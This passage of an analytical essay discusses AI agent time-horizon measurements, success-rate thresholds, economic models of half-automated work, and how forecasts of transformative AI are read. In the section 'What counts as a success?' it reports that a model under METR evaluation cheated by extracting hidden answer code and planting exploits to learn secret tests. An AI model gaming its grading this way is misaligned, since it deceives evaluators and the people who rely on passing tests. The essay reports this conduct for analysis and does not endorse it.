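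In Ord, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted that AI agents probably don't have a constant risk of failure. He used a typical k of about 0.6, which makes a big difference at high success rates. Here are the horizons for an AI whose 50 percent horizon is 59 minutes:

| Success rate | Constant risk | Logistic curve, β = 1 | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 hours | 8.9 hours | 7.3 hours |
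| 50% | 59 minutes | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 99% | 51 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 seconds |

We can't tell from the data which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and the logistic curve for another seven. The two curves are nearly the same for success rates between 20 and 80 percent, where most of the evidence is. He estimates that telling them apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. Ord reports that the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull fits as under the logistic fits. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

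Even a perfect curve might not show how the risk changes within a task. Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that these curves combine what happens during a task with differences between tasks. Ord raised a similar worry in a footnote to his original paper.

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an AI, with a half-life of four hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The risk of failure is constant within every task. On one-hour tasks, the AI succeeds at 84 percent of the easy ones and 6 percent of the hard ones, or 45 percent overall. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds at 71 percent of the easy ones and less than 1 percent of the hard ones, or 36 percent overall. If all tasks had the same constant risk, doubling the length would have reduced the overall success rate from 45 percent to 20 percent. Someone who saw only the averages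 would wrongly conclude that the risk falls as the AI works.

Zhao solves this by looking at repeated runs. In this example, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is 36 percent, the same as the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. These chances always match if the risk of failure is constant within each task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. If the risk falls during a task, the single task that matches two runs is more than twice as long, and if the risk rises, it is less than twice as long.

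When Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs, no model's results clearly indicated a falling risk, and the results for the five most capable models in the original data indicated a rising one. Results from the newer data were mixed, and the evidence for a rising risk among the best models disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on.

The test depends on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, including the one about the mix of tasks. A rising risk might mean that mistakes build up, or that long tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests. Zhao thinks deciding between these explanations will require experiments with the same task at several lengths.

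The debate matters for understanding AI agents, but anyone who needs 99 percent reliability can't wait for it to be settled, and shouldn't rely on any figure in the table's bottom row. Zhao cites one encouraging result about repeated runs. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that requiring success on four runs instead of one shortens the 50 percent horizon by a factor of only about 2.4. If the runs were independent and all tasks of a given length were equally hard, METR's curve with β equal to 1 would give a factor of more than five.

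### How much the estimates depend on METR's methods

Even a 50 percent horizon is hard to estimate for the best models of 2026, because they are close to the limit of METR's task suite. In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much reasonable changes in method would alter its results, and found that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was especially sensitive.

METR's standard method gave Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. Excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the suite, reduced it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from the five RE-Bench research problems, on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

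Replacing the logistic curve with reasonable alternatives changed the 50 percent horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of about two. The 50 percent horizon was therefore more stable, although neither was very stable.

In one experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

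On METR's standard curve, the 80 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 is about an hour and ten minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fraction was a quarter. Some of this apparent lag in reliability probably comes from the curve. METR predicted held-out results better when it gave every AI the same slope. With a shared slope, the 80 percent horizon is the same fraction of the 50 percent horizon for every model, so the two have to grow at the same rate. That supports METR's claim that the choice of success rate matters little for the trend.

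Measurements of how long tasks take humans add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80 percent of timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks are probably in the suite's longest band because someone overestimated their length. Correcting for this might reduce the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent, though METR has little confidence in the size of the correction. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions about analysis.

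Nguyen and Fithian tested whether tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. They estimated the difficulty of each of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human completion time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length except between two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. This is why time horizons grow so easily in that range.

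Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's shared-slope version on all 12 of their measures. Estimates changed most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and hardly changed for the strongest models. But a flat stretch in a curve is a problem for any threshold that falls inside it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 percent horizon is well outside the flat stretch, but its 80 percent horizon, at about 15 minutes, is in the middle of it.

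*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found a nearly straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81 percent of the variation in METR's original tasks. The two results are compatible because a straight line can fit well over a range from seconds to many hours and still miss a flat stretch in the middle. *BRIDGE* also estimated that 50 percent horizons double about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure.

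### What counts as a success?

Choosing a success rate requires first deciding what counts as a success. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed that this decision can matter more than the choice between 50 and 80 percent. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the secret tests used to grade its work.

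METR calculated the 50 percent horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure could underestimate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model for work nobody asked for. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

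For an employer, METR's standard rule is the most sensible of the three, and may even be too generous. A program that passes its tests by cheating looks finished, so it takes more work to check than an honest failure, which is often obvious. That extra work raises R in the programmer's calculation, which raises the success rate she needs.

### Comparing AI with people at each task length

A fixed success rate can also be unfair to AI, because people fail too, and more often on longer tasks. An alternative is to compare AI and human success rates at every task length and find where the two curves cross, which is the longest task length at which AI still does at least as well as people.

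Write h₁ and β₁ for the AI's curve and h₂ and β₂ for the human one. Both are logistic curves, so they cross where

log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) ÷ (β₁ − β₂)

On METR's original suite, GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes and a slope (β) of about 0.84. METR's human participants had a horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56. GPT-5 was more reliable than the participants on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours, where the two curves cross, and less reliable on longer ones, because human success falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

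When the two slopes are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the calculated crossover becomes enormous. Claude Opus 4.5's slope is nearly the same as the human slope, so its crossover is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. This means only that its fitted curve was above the human one over the whole range METR had tested.

The result also depends heavily on how well people do. On METR's curve, their success rate on 16-hour tasks is about 22 percent. If better incentives had raised that to 50 percent without changing their success rate on one-minute tasks, the crossover for Opus 4.5 would fall from 800,000 years to about 36 minutes.

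People could probably do better than METR's participants did. Ho explains that many of them failed because they lacked the right expertise, or gave up after getting bored or interrupted. Their pay also encouraged them to guess quickly or abandon a task for one they expected to pay more. Extending their curve to tasks that take a month of working time gives them about a 7 percent chance of success. Employees probably succeed more often than that, because companies would be unlikely to start month-long software projects if 93 percent of them failed.

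Comparing AI with people is still the right way to find out whether it can replace them. The comparison would need human participants who know the field and have a reason to finish, and it should record what happens when they fail. An employee who can't do a task will often say so before the deadline, which does much less harm than a hidden mistake.

### Which uses suit 50 percent?

A 50 percent threshold works well for comparing models and tracking their progress, provided the test has enough tasks above and below the horizon. It is also informative about work that people can check quickly, such as code with thorough tests or mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Even for this work, a developer deciding what to delegate should compare the time it takes to check the work with the time it takes to do it. Depending on that ratio, the right threshold could be 5 percent or 80 percent.

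If no one will check an AI's work, the acceptable failure rate depends on how much damage a failure does. When the job requires 98 or 99 percent success, no existing time horizon can show whether an AI is good enough, and a company would do better to test the AI on that specific job. A firm that processes thousands of similar invoices could try the AI on 300 of them. An AI with a 1 percent failure rate would get all 300 right only about 5 percent of the time, so a perfect score would be decent evidence that the true failure rate was below 1 percent. This is far easier than measuring a general 99 percent horizon, because the firm only needs to know how well the AI handles invoices.

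Some dangerous capabilities call for a threshold below 50 percent. A criminal who uses AI to break into computer systems may need only one success, as long as the failures don't give him away. With a 10 percent chance on each of ten independent attempts, he would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. For the AI in the table above, tasks with a 10 percent chance of success are at least three times as long as its 50 percent horizon.

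For a milestone like Karnofsky's, where AI does the work unaided, 50 percent is too low for most jobs because someone still has to find out which half of the work is wrong. A better standard would be the success rate of competent people on the same tasks, with a separate limit on serious mistakes that nobody notices. Until researchers have better data on how often people succeed, a forecaster using this standard will have to estimate the human rate as well as the AI's.

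## Would AI that can do half of human work transform society?

Suppose AI can do half of all paid work unaided, as reliably as competent people and at no greater cost. Karnofsky thought AI with roughly this much ability would probably change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Simple arithmetic suggests the change would be much smaller, unless AI soon took over much more of the work or the half it could do included research.

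### How to recognise a transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone sort AI into three levels by the change it could cause. The change is practically irreversible at every level, but it gets broader and more extreme with each level.

| Level | Change | Historical comparison | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly in one area of society | Nuclear weapons in warfare | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
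| Transformative | In most important aspects of life, with higher productivity across the economy | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | AI that people can instruct in ordinary language |
| Radically transformative | Extreme enough to alter long-run measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that can do most economically relevant tasks |

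Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs in the bottom row, even though Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term for the middle row. They think radically transformative AI would probably develop from systems that can do the majority of economically relevant tasks, but they don't calculate whether a bare majority would be enough.

Economists and forecasters often use economic growth to identify change on this scale. In a discussion of an article from his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky said he liked the definition of transformative AI in an earlier forecasting report by Cotra. It requires software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming it is profitable to use and used everywhere. The world economy grows by roughly 3 percent a year, so this would mean growth of about 30 percent. Tom Davidson used the same figure as the threshold for "explosive growth" in a 2021 report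 for Open Philanthropy. An economy growing at 30 percent a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

Some economists use the word "transformative" for slower growth than that. Korinek and colleagues apply it to their extreme scenario, in which American GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to 2030. This is nearly eight times the 2 percent they expect without AI, so it would narrowly miss a tenfold threshold.

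Growth figures can also miss important changes. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on how GDP leaves out free digital products and improvements in personalised services. A reader of Cold Takes pointed out that AI could change who holds power or which values last even if the economy grew by only 1 percent a year for 150 years. A growth threshold is therefore more useful for confirming a transformation than for ruling one out.

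### Has the computer age already passed the test?

The same reader argued that computers may already have matched the industrial revolution. The world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840, but grew to roughly 30 times its size between 1940 and 2020. Software was essential to much of the recent growth, but was only one of several causes.

Karnofsky replied that his concept was vague and that he wouldn't simply hand it to expert forecasters, but that most people could get a good idea of what he meant. With this reply, he concedes most of the objection. A better reply is that the industrial revolution stands out because it changed how fast the economy could grow, not because of total growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who compares it to a phase transition, after which "the old parameters no longer hold".

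The reader's figures suggest that computers did nothing similar. The world economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, when few businesses had a computer, so it grew at least 4.5 percent a year. If it grew thirtyfold over the whole period, it grew no more than about 4.3 percent a year after 1965. These are rough estimates, but growth doesn't seem to have accelerated as computers spread. It might have slowed without them, so computers were still enormously important, probably about as important as electricity.

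The same test applies to AI. If growth stayed at 3 percent and AI became the main reason for it, AI would be an important successor to the computer, but it would not have started a new economic era.

### What if half of all work became free?

Imagine a joiner who spends eight hours on each table, four on designs and paperwork and four in the workshop. If AI takes over the designs and paperwork at no cost, he can make two tables in the time one used to take. Better AI won't raise his output further, because each table still takes four hours in the workshop.

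The same reasoning gives a limit for the whole economy. If AI takes over a share s of working time, output can rise to

Y = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

times its previous level. With s equal to one half, output doubles. Over ten years, that adds about 7 percent a year to growth. Here are the limits for other shares, along with a more generous version that allows for substitution:

| Share of working time | Limit on output | Added growth over ten years | Limit with some substitution (σ = 0.5) |
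|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% a year | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 15% a year | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% a year | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 58% a year | 10,000 times |

Doubling economic output once equals about 23 years of ordinary growth. If that happened in ten years, growth would be extraordinary for the decade but would then fall back unless something else sustained it. For output to grow 30 percent a year for ten years, AI would have to take over about 93 percent of working time.

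The calculation generously assumes that AI's work is free and instant, that everyone uses it, and that there are enough machines, materials and customers for the extra output. It also assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over moves into the remaining work and does it as well as the people already there. If no designers or clerks could learn joinery, the number of tables wouldn't rise.

In other ways, it is too pessimistic. It assumes that AI's share never rises above half, that the remaining work never becomes more productive, and that people need the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. But the joiner might use the free designs to plan his cuts so well that each table takes only three hours in the workshop, in which case design would have replaced some of the joinery.

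To allow for this, we can use σ, Korinek and colleagues' measure of how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. For values of σ below 1, the limit becomes

Y = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

With σ equal to zero, this is the original formula. With their value of 0.5, the limit is the square of the original limit, so output could quadruple. If σ were 1 or more, there would be no limit.

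These limits are so large only because they treat AI's work as free. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI reduces the cost of the work it does by 55 percent. If AI did that for half of the work, then with fixed proportions (σ = 0), the same output would cost 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725 of what it did before, and output could rise by 38 percent. With σ at 0.5, output could rise by 43 percent. Until AI's work becomes very cheap, its price matters much more than which of these two values σ takes.

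### A fuller economic model

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is close to a direct test of a 50 percent milestone. In it, AI affects tasks by 2030 that accounted for half of all wages in 2024. People use AI for 60 percent of the instances of those tasks, so it is involved in 30 percent of all work. AI does the work outright in 90 percent of the instances where it is used and helps a person in the rest.

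| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Growth over the preceding year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues regard the extreme scenario as bigger and faster than any previous economic event. Its speed accounts for much of the difference. The same 32 percent gain spread over 20 years would have added only about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth.

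The 15.4 percent is also the growth rate for a single year. GDP grows by an average of about 10 percent a year between mid-2026 and 2030, and growth is fastest at the end, when AI is spreading quickly to more work. Once AI had spread to all the work it could do, most of this extra growth would disappear unless AI's abilities kept improving.

The model includes several things that the joiner's calculation leaves out, such as capital, which matters because companies have to build the computers that do the automated work. The scenario assumes that when the price of renting capital is 1 percent higher, investors supply 3 percent more of it. The gain in GDP would shrink from 32 to 21 percent if they supplied only 1 percent more, and rise to 43 percent if they supplied any amount at the usual return.

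Workers also need time to change occupation, for example from software engineer to electrician. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed, and the economy loses what they could have produced.

In this model, new tasks for people mainly affect who gets the income and don't raise output by themselves. In the modest scenario, people gain one new task for every two that AI automates. In the extreme scenario they gain none, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, a fall that new tasks would slow. The model probably understates the value of new tasks, because some would produce things that nobody can buy today.

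*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, uses only a single fixed number to represent how far AI and human work depend on each other. It also leaves out regulations that could reserve some work, such as judging court cases, for people long after AI has learned to do it.

### Will the remaining work hold everything back?

The economist Charles Jones, who worked on the model with Korinek, calls the tasks that limit output "weak links". For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

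People have been automating work for a long time without causing a growth explosion, which supports his view. Research by Jones and Christopher Tonetti attributes around half of past economic growth to automation, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a Markus' Academy summary of a conversation with them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that on individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Automation therefore keeps raising output as machines improve, but the tasks people still do improve more slowly and increasingly limit the total.

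Their model's implications for AI depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a result in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner. The disagreement is more about how long an economy would stay at the halfway point than about what AI could do for it there.

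It also matters which half AI can't do. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates economist Pascual Restrepo's formal definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Restrepo calls such work essential and the rest accessory. An economy could probably become a thousand times richer without more string quartets, but perhaps not without more electricity. If the half AI couldn't do were mostly accessory work, it might hardly slow growth.

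Even a true bottleneck can leave room for enormous growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking is the ultimate weak link, and that the last 1 percent of essential oversight would prevent explosive growth even if AI did 99 percent of the execution. In that case, the joiner's formula limits the increase in output to a hundredfold, and an economy that came anywhere near that limit would have been transformed.

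Some recent models allow explosive growth despite bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode if automation advances fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth explodes even when tasks depend strongly on one another, because data makes automated tasks more productive, allows AI to take over new ones and never wears out. Output in these models becomes infinite by some date, which can't happen, but growth could still become very fast before a physical limit stopped it. The explosion in both models depends on automation continuing, so neither shows that AI stuck at half of all work could cause one.

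### Could research alone be enough?

Korinek and colleagues put research and development at about 3.5 percent of American GDP. AI that automated all of it would still be far below the 50 percent threshold, but might have a much larger effect than AI that did all of the country's office administration.

Karnofsky calls this kind of AI PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It could do essentially everything people now do to speed up science and technology. He thinks it would make science progress faster than ever before, partly because the AI would develop better technology, including better AI, which would then do more research.

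The reader of Cold Takes questioned the speed of this loop. A scientist from the past might say that computers have already automated most of science, since they do nearly all the calculations. Going from 90 to 99 percent automation could take years, and growth might stay at familiar rates throughout. By the joiner's formula, that step raises the limit on research output from ten to a hundred times the original level. Growth would be explosive if the step took two years but not if it took a century.

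New ideas also get harder to find. Based on past research productivity, Korinek and colleagues assume that the stock of ideas eventually grows in proportion to research input raised to the power of 0.35. If AI did half of research work for free, research could double, and the stock of ideas would end up about 27 percent larger than otherwise. A thousandfold increase in research input would make it about 11 times larger. That increase would probably transform society, but laboratories and materials would also have to increase a thousandfold, and the full effect would take decades.

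In their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI. They say this is likely a lower bound, because the model ends in 2030 and leaves out some of the ways research could speed up automation. Karnofsky's feedback loop depends on those effects, so the model isn't evidence against it.

Another economist, Ben Jones, offers a more direct challenge. Agrawal and colleagues summarise his argument that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. For example, a drug company with brilliant AI chemists would still have to wait to see whether patients recovered. Jones also finds that it matters more for AI to cover many research tasks than to be superhuman at a few.

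AI that could do far less than half of all work could therefore transform society, provided that work included nearly all research. Doing only half of research almost certainly wouldn't be enough. Automating nearly all research would cover a small share of wages, but it is a very demanding milestone because research includes laboratory work as well as thinking.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

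Cotra proposes milestones that don't depend on counting tasks. In a 2026 article on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it suddenly stopped working, or if all the machines did.

- **Adequacy:** AI can keep producing some output without any people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would reduce output more than losing all the people would.
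- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left.

No major sector of the economy has ever been adequate in this sense. Farmers would probably lose well over 90 percent of their yields if they had to give up their machines, but without people the tractors would sit idle and output would fall by 100 percent. The two losses can add up to more than 100 percent because people and machines depend on each other.

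Parity is therefore different from doing half of the tasks. Suppose a laboratory's work consists of ten tasks that take people equal amounts of time, and AI does five of them at no cost. Losing the AI would halve output, because people would have to do all ten tasks, but losing the people would reduce output to zero, because nobody could do the other five. The laboratory has a coverage share of 50 percent but hasn't reached adequacy, let alone parity. Even if AI did nine of the ten tasks, losing the people would be worse than losing the AI.

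A laboratory can also reach parity while people still do half of the tasks. Suppose AI can do all ten tasks but is slow at five, so people keep those. If losing the people would reduce output by 40 percent and losing the AI would reduce it by 50 percent, the laboratory has passed parity. Adequacy and parity require AI to be able to do every essential task, even if it does some badly, while a coverage share measures how many tasks it does well.

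It may be hard to notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely keep it going. Cotra thinks that if AI agents replaced everyone in AI research today, they would probably get stuck within weeks, though she isn't sure. She previously defined "full automation" of AI research as the point when firing a leading company's whole technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25 percent. She now places that point somewhat beyond parity.

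AI has already reached supremacy in chess. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible for a given amount of money would use computers alone, because a human partner would add nothing.

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. She expects parity in research to give the world the equivalent of millions of AI researchers instead of thousands. They could develop systems that learn new skills, such as operating robots, from much less data, and the robots could then take over production. She thinks that if AI reached supremacy in production, people would be worse than useless at achieving any physical goal with a measurable result.

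Her account explains how AI could remove one bottleneck after another, which a coverage share can't. But she assumes that once research is automated, the rest mainly requires installing AI in enough places and building enough machinery. Ben Jones's bottlenecks are reasons to think this installation and construction could be the slow part.

### Is being better than half of skilled adults enough?

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, considers Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI" a plausible threshold for transformative AI. AI at this level performs at least as well as half of skilled adults, and Morris and colleagues wrote that it might cause rapid social change. Convergence Analysis contrasts this with Ben Garfinkel's historical work, where he proposes near-complete automation as the threshold.

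The two thresholds are closer than they look, because Competent AGI would cover far more than half of office work. In the United States, cognitive occupations employ about 62 percent of workers. If AI did all of their work for free, output could rise to about 2.7 times its previous level according to the joiner's formula, or roughly 10 percent a year over ten years. That growth would be huge, but still a third of the rate for explosive growth.

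Convergence Analysis also uses a lower standard for transformation than Karnofsky does. It requires significant, irreversible changes that affect all of society, a standard that electricity would meet. It suggests that AI could cause such changes when it automates "a large fraction of current tasks". The argument is convincing by that standard, but it doesn't show that AI as good as a median professional would bring about another industrial revolution.

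Even Competent AGI would change little until people used it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of tasks but that people used it in only about 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, so it was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work. If AI could do half of all tasks and people used it for 8 percent of them, it would do 4 percent of the work. That is the same share as in the modest scenario, where GDP rises by less than 2 percent.

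Convergence Analysis expects the delay to be short because people now adopt new technology faster than they used to. It adds that if transformative AI takes the form of independent agents, the pace may depend more on the agents' goals and abilities than on when people choose to adopt them. This could be true of work done entirely on computers, but to run a hospital, an agent would still need the hospital's permission or a way to take control without it.

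### Necessary, sufficient or only an indicator?

AI that can do half of human work would probably change society as much as electricity did, provided people used it widely. If AI then stopped improving, the change wouldn't match the industrial revolution, because output would settle at a higher level and growth would slow down again. AI could also transform society without doing half of all work, by automating nearly all of research.

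AI's ability to do 50 percent of human work is therefore an indicator of transformation, and a more useful one when reported with the share of work AI actually does and how fast both shares are rising. Society would have time to adjust to being richer if AI took 30 years to reach 50 percent and then stayed there. But if AI went from 30 to 50 percent in two years, it might reach 90 percent before most people had adjusted to 50.

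## How does a capability milestone differ from a forecast that names a year such as 2035?

A capability milestone is a condition that AI either meets or doesn't, such as being able to do half of all paid tasks, and it doesn't include a date. A forecast adds a probability and a deadline, such as a 55 percent chance that AI will meet that condition by the end of 2035. A year can also appear in a scenario, such as one about what schools should be teaching by 2035 if AI meets the condition that year. Someone writing a scenario assumes a date in order to study what would follow, and needn't think the date is likely.

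The phrase "transformative AI by 2035" could mean any of the three, so two people can argue about it without noticing that one is predicting and the other is only planning.

### From a milestone to a median date

Let T be the date when AI first reaches some stated milestone. A forecast for 2035 is the probability that T comes no later than the end of that year:

P(T ≤ 2035)

A forecaster who gives this probability for every year has a timeline. Her median date is the earliest year m for which

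P(T ≤ m) ≥ 0.5

The single most likely year is usually earlier than a forecaster's median date, because AI can't reach the milestone before today but might take a century to get there. The average date is often useless, because it is infinite if she thinks there is any chance that AI never reaches the milestone. If she thinks that chance is above 50 percent, she has no median date either.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 55 percent chance that AI will be able to do half of paid tasks by 2035, and a 20 percent chance that it will have raised world economic growth tenfold by then. These numbers are compatible. If growth can rise that much only after AI can do half of paid tasks, her numbers imply that AI that reaches the task milestone by 2035 has a 0.20 ÷ 0.55 = 36 percent chance of also reaching the growth milestone by then. If 5 of her 20 percentage points are for cases where AI raises growth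 tenfold by automating research but still can't do half of paid tasks by 2035, this chance falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.55 = 27 percent.

Two journalists who interview her could both report her views accurately and still disagree about whether she expects transformative AI by 2035. One uses the term for AI that can do half of paid tasks, which she thinks is likely by then, while the other uses it for AI that has raised growth tenfold, which she thinks is unlikely.

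### Two different 50 percents

The same forecaster might give these probabilities for three levels of coverage:

| Milestone | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 25 percent of paid tasks | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| AI can do 50 percent of paid tasks | 25% | 55% | 80% |
| AI can do 90 percent of paid tasks | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The percentages in the left-hand column describe what AI can do, and the rest describe how confident she is. Her median date is 2030 for AI that can do a quarter of paid tasks and 2045 for AI that can do nine tenths, so a 50 percent probability can apply to any share of tasks. Her probabilities only have to be consistent, which means they can't fall as the deadline gets later or rise as the milestone gets harder.

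Her 55 percent is the probability that AI will be able to do at least half of tasks by 2035, not the share of tasks it will be able to do. Another forecaster might think there is a 55 percent chance that AI will do nearly everything by 2035, and that otherwise it will stall at 30 percent of tasks. He would also give a 55 percent chance that AI reaches half by then, even though he thinks the share will almost certainly be far from half.

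### Why a median year isn't a prediction

In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought's newsletter, Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but gives only a 27 percent chance that AI will reach the milestone by then. His median is 2030. He gives a 10 percent chance that it will happen by 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it will happen after 2050.

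His numbers leave about 23 percent for 2029 and 2030 together, so the chance that AI reaches the milestone in 2030 is probably a little over one in ten. Anyone who hears "2030" and expects the milestone that year has badly misunderstood him. Ord thinks most people hear a named year this way, as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining the predicted event hasn't happened yet."

A median date also moves as time passes, even if the forecaster never changes his mind. If AI hasn't reached the milestone by year a, the chance that it will do so by a later year b becomes

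P(T ≤ b | T > a) = (P(T ≤ b) − P(T ≤ a)) ÷ (1 − P(T ≤ a))

where the vertical line means "given that". Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms, with 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for everything later. If the current term ends in January 2029 and AI still hasn't reached the milestone, the next term will have a 35 ÷ 72 = 49 percent chance. Kokotajlo's median will then be just after January 2033, about three years later than it is now.

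He would not have changed the milestone or his original probabilities, though critics might accuse him of moving the goalposts. In practice he would also have learned a lot about AI by then, which could make the date earlier or later.

### Two early forecasts for 2036

In the 2016 post where he defined transformative AI, Karnofsky put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce a figure of at least 10 percent, and highly confident that it would produce at least 1 percent.

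Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because he thought most of them had answered without much thought. He relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. He admitted that the three were his friends, not a representative sample, and that he couldn't expect to convince readers with conversations nobody had written up. Still, a 10 percent chance was enough for him to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He based that decision on the 10 percent chance rather than on his median date.

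Five years later, Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, gave his own overall forecast alongside several that used different methods:

| Basis of the forecast | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Basic facts about AI research | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall view | Over 10% | About 50% by 2060 | About two thirds |

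The biological anchors figures draw on a 2020 report by Cotra. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody would be able to afford it. The forecast in the middle row is based only on how long people have been trying to build such AI, how much they have invested, and the fact that they haven't succeeded yet. Its probability doesn't reach 50 percent this century.

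Karnofsky's two forecasts for 2036 gave almost the same probability for different milestones. In 2016 he used his more detailed definition, which includes the wage description. In *AI Timelines* he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He explained in a footnote that he had simplified by putting forecasts of somewhat different things in one table. All of them were for AI at least as capable as PASTA, his name for AI that can automate science, so he thought the probabilities were probably too low for PASTA itself.

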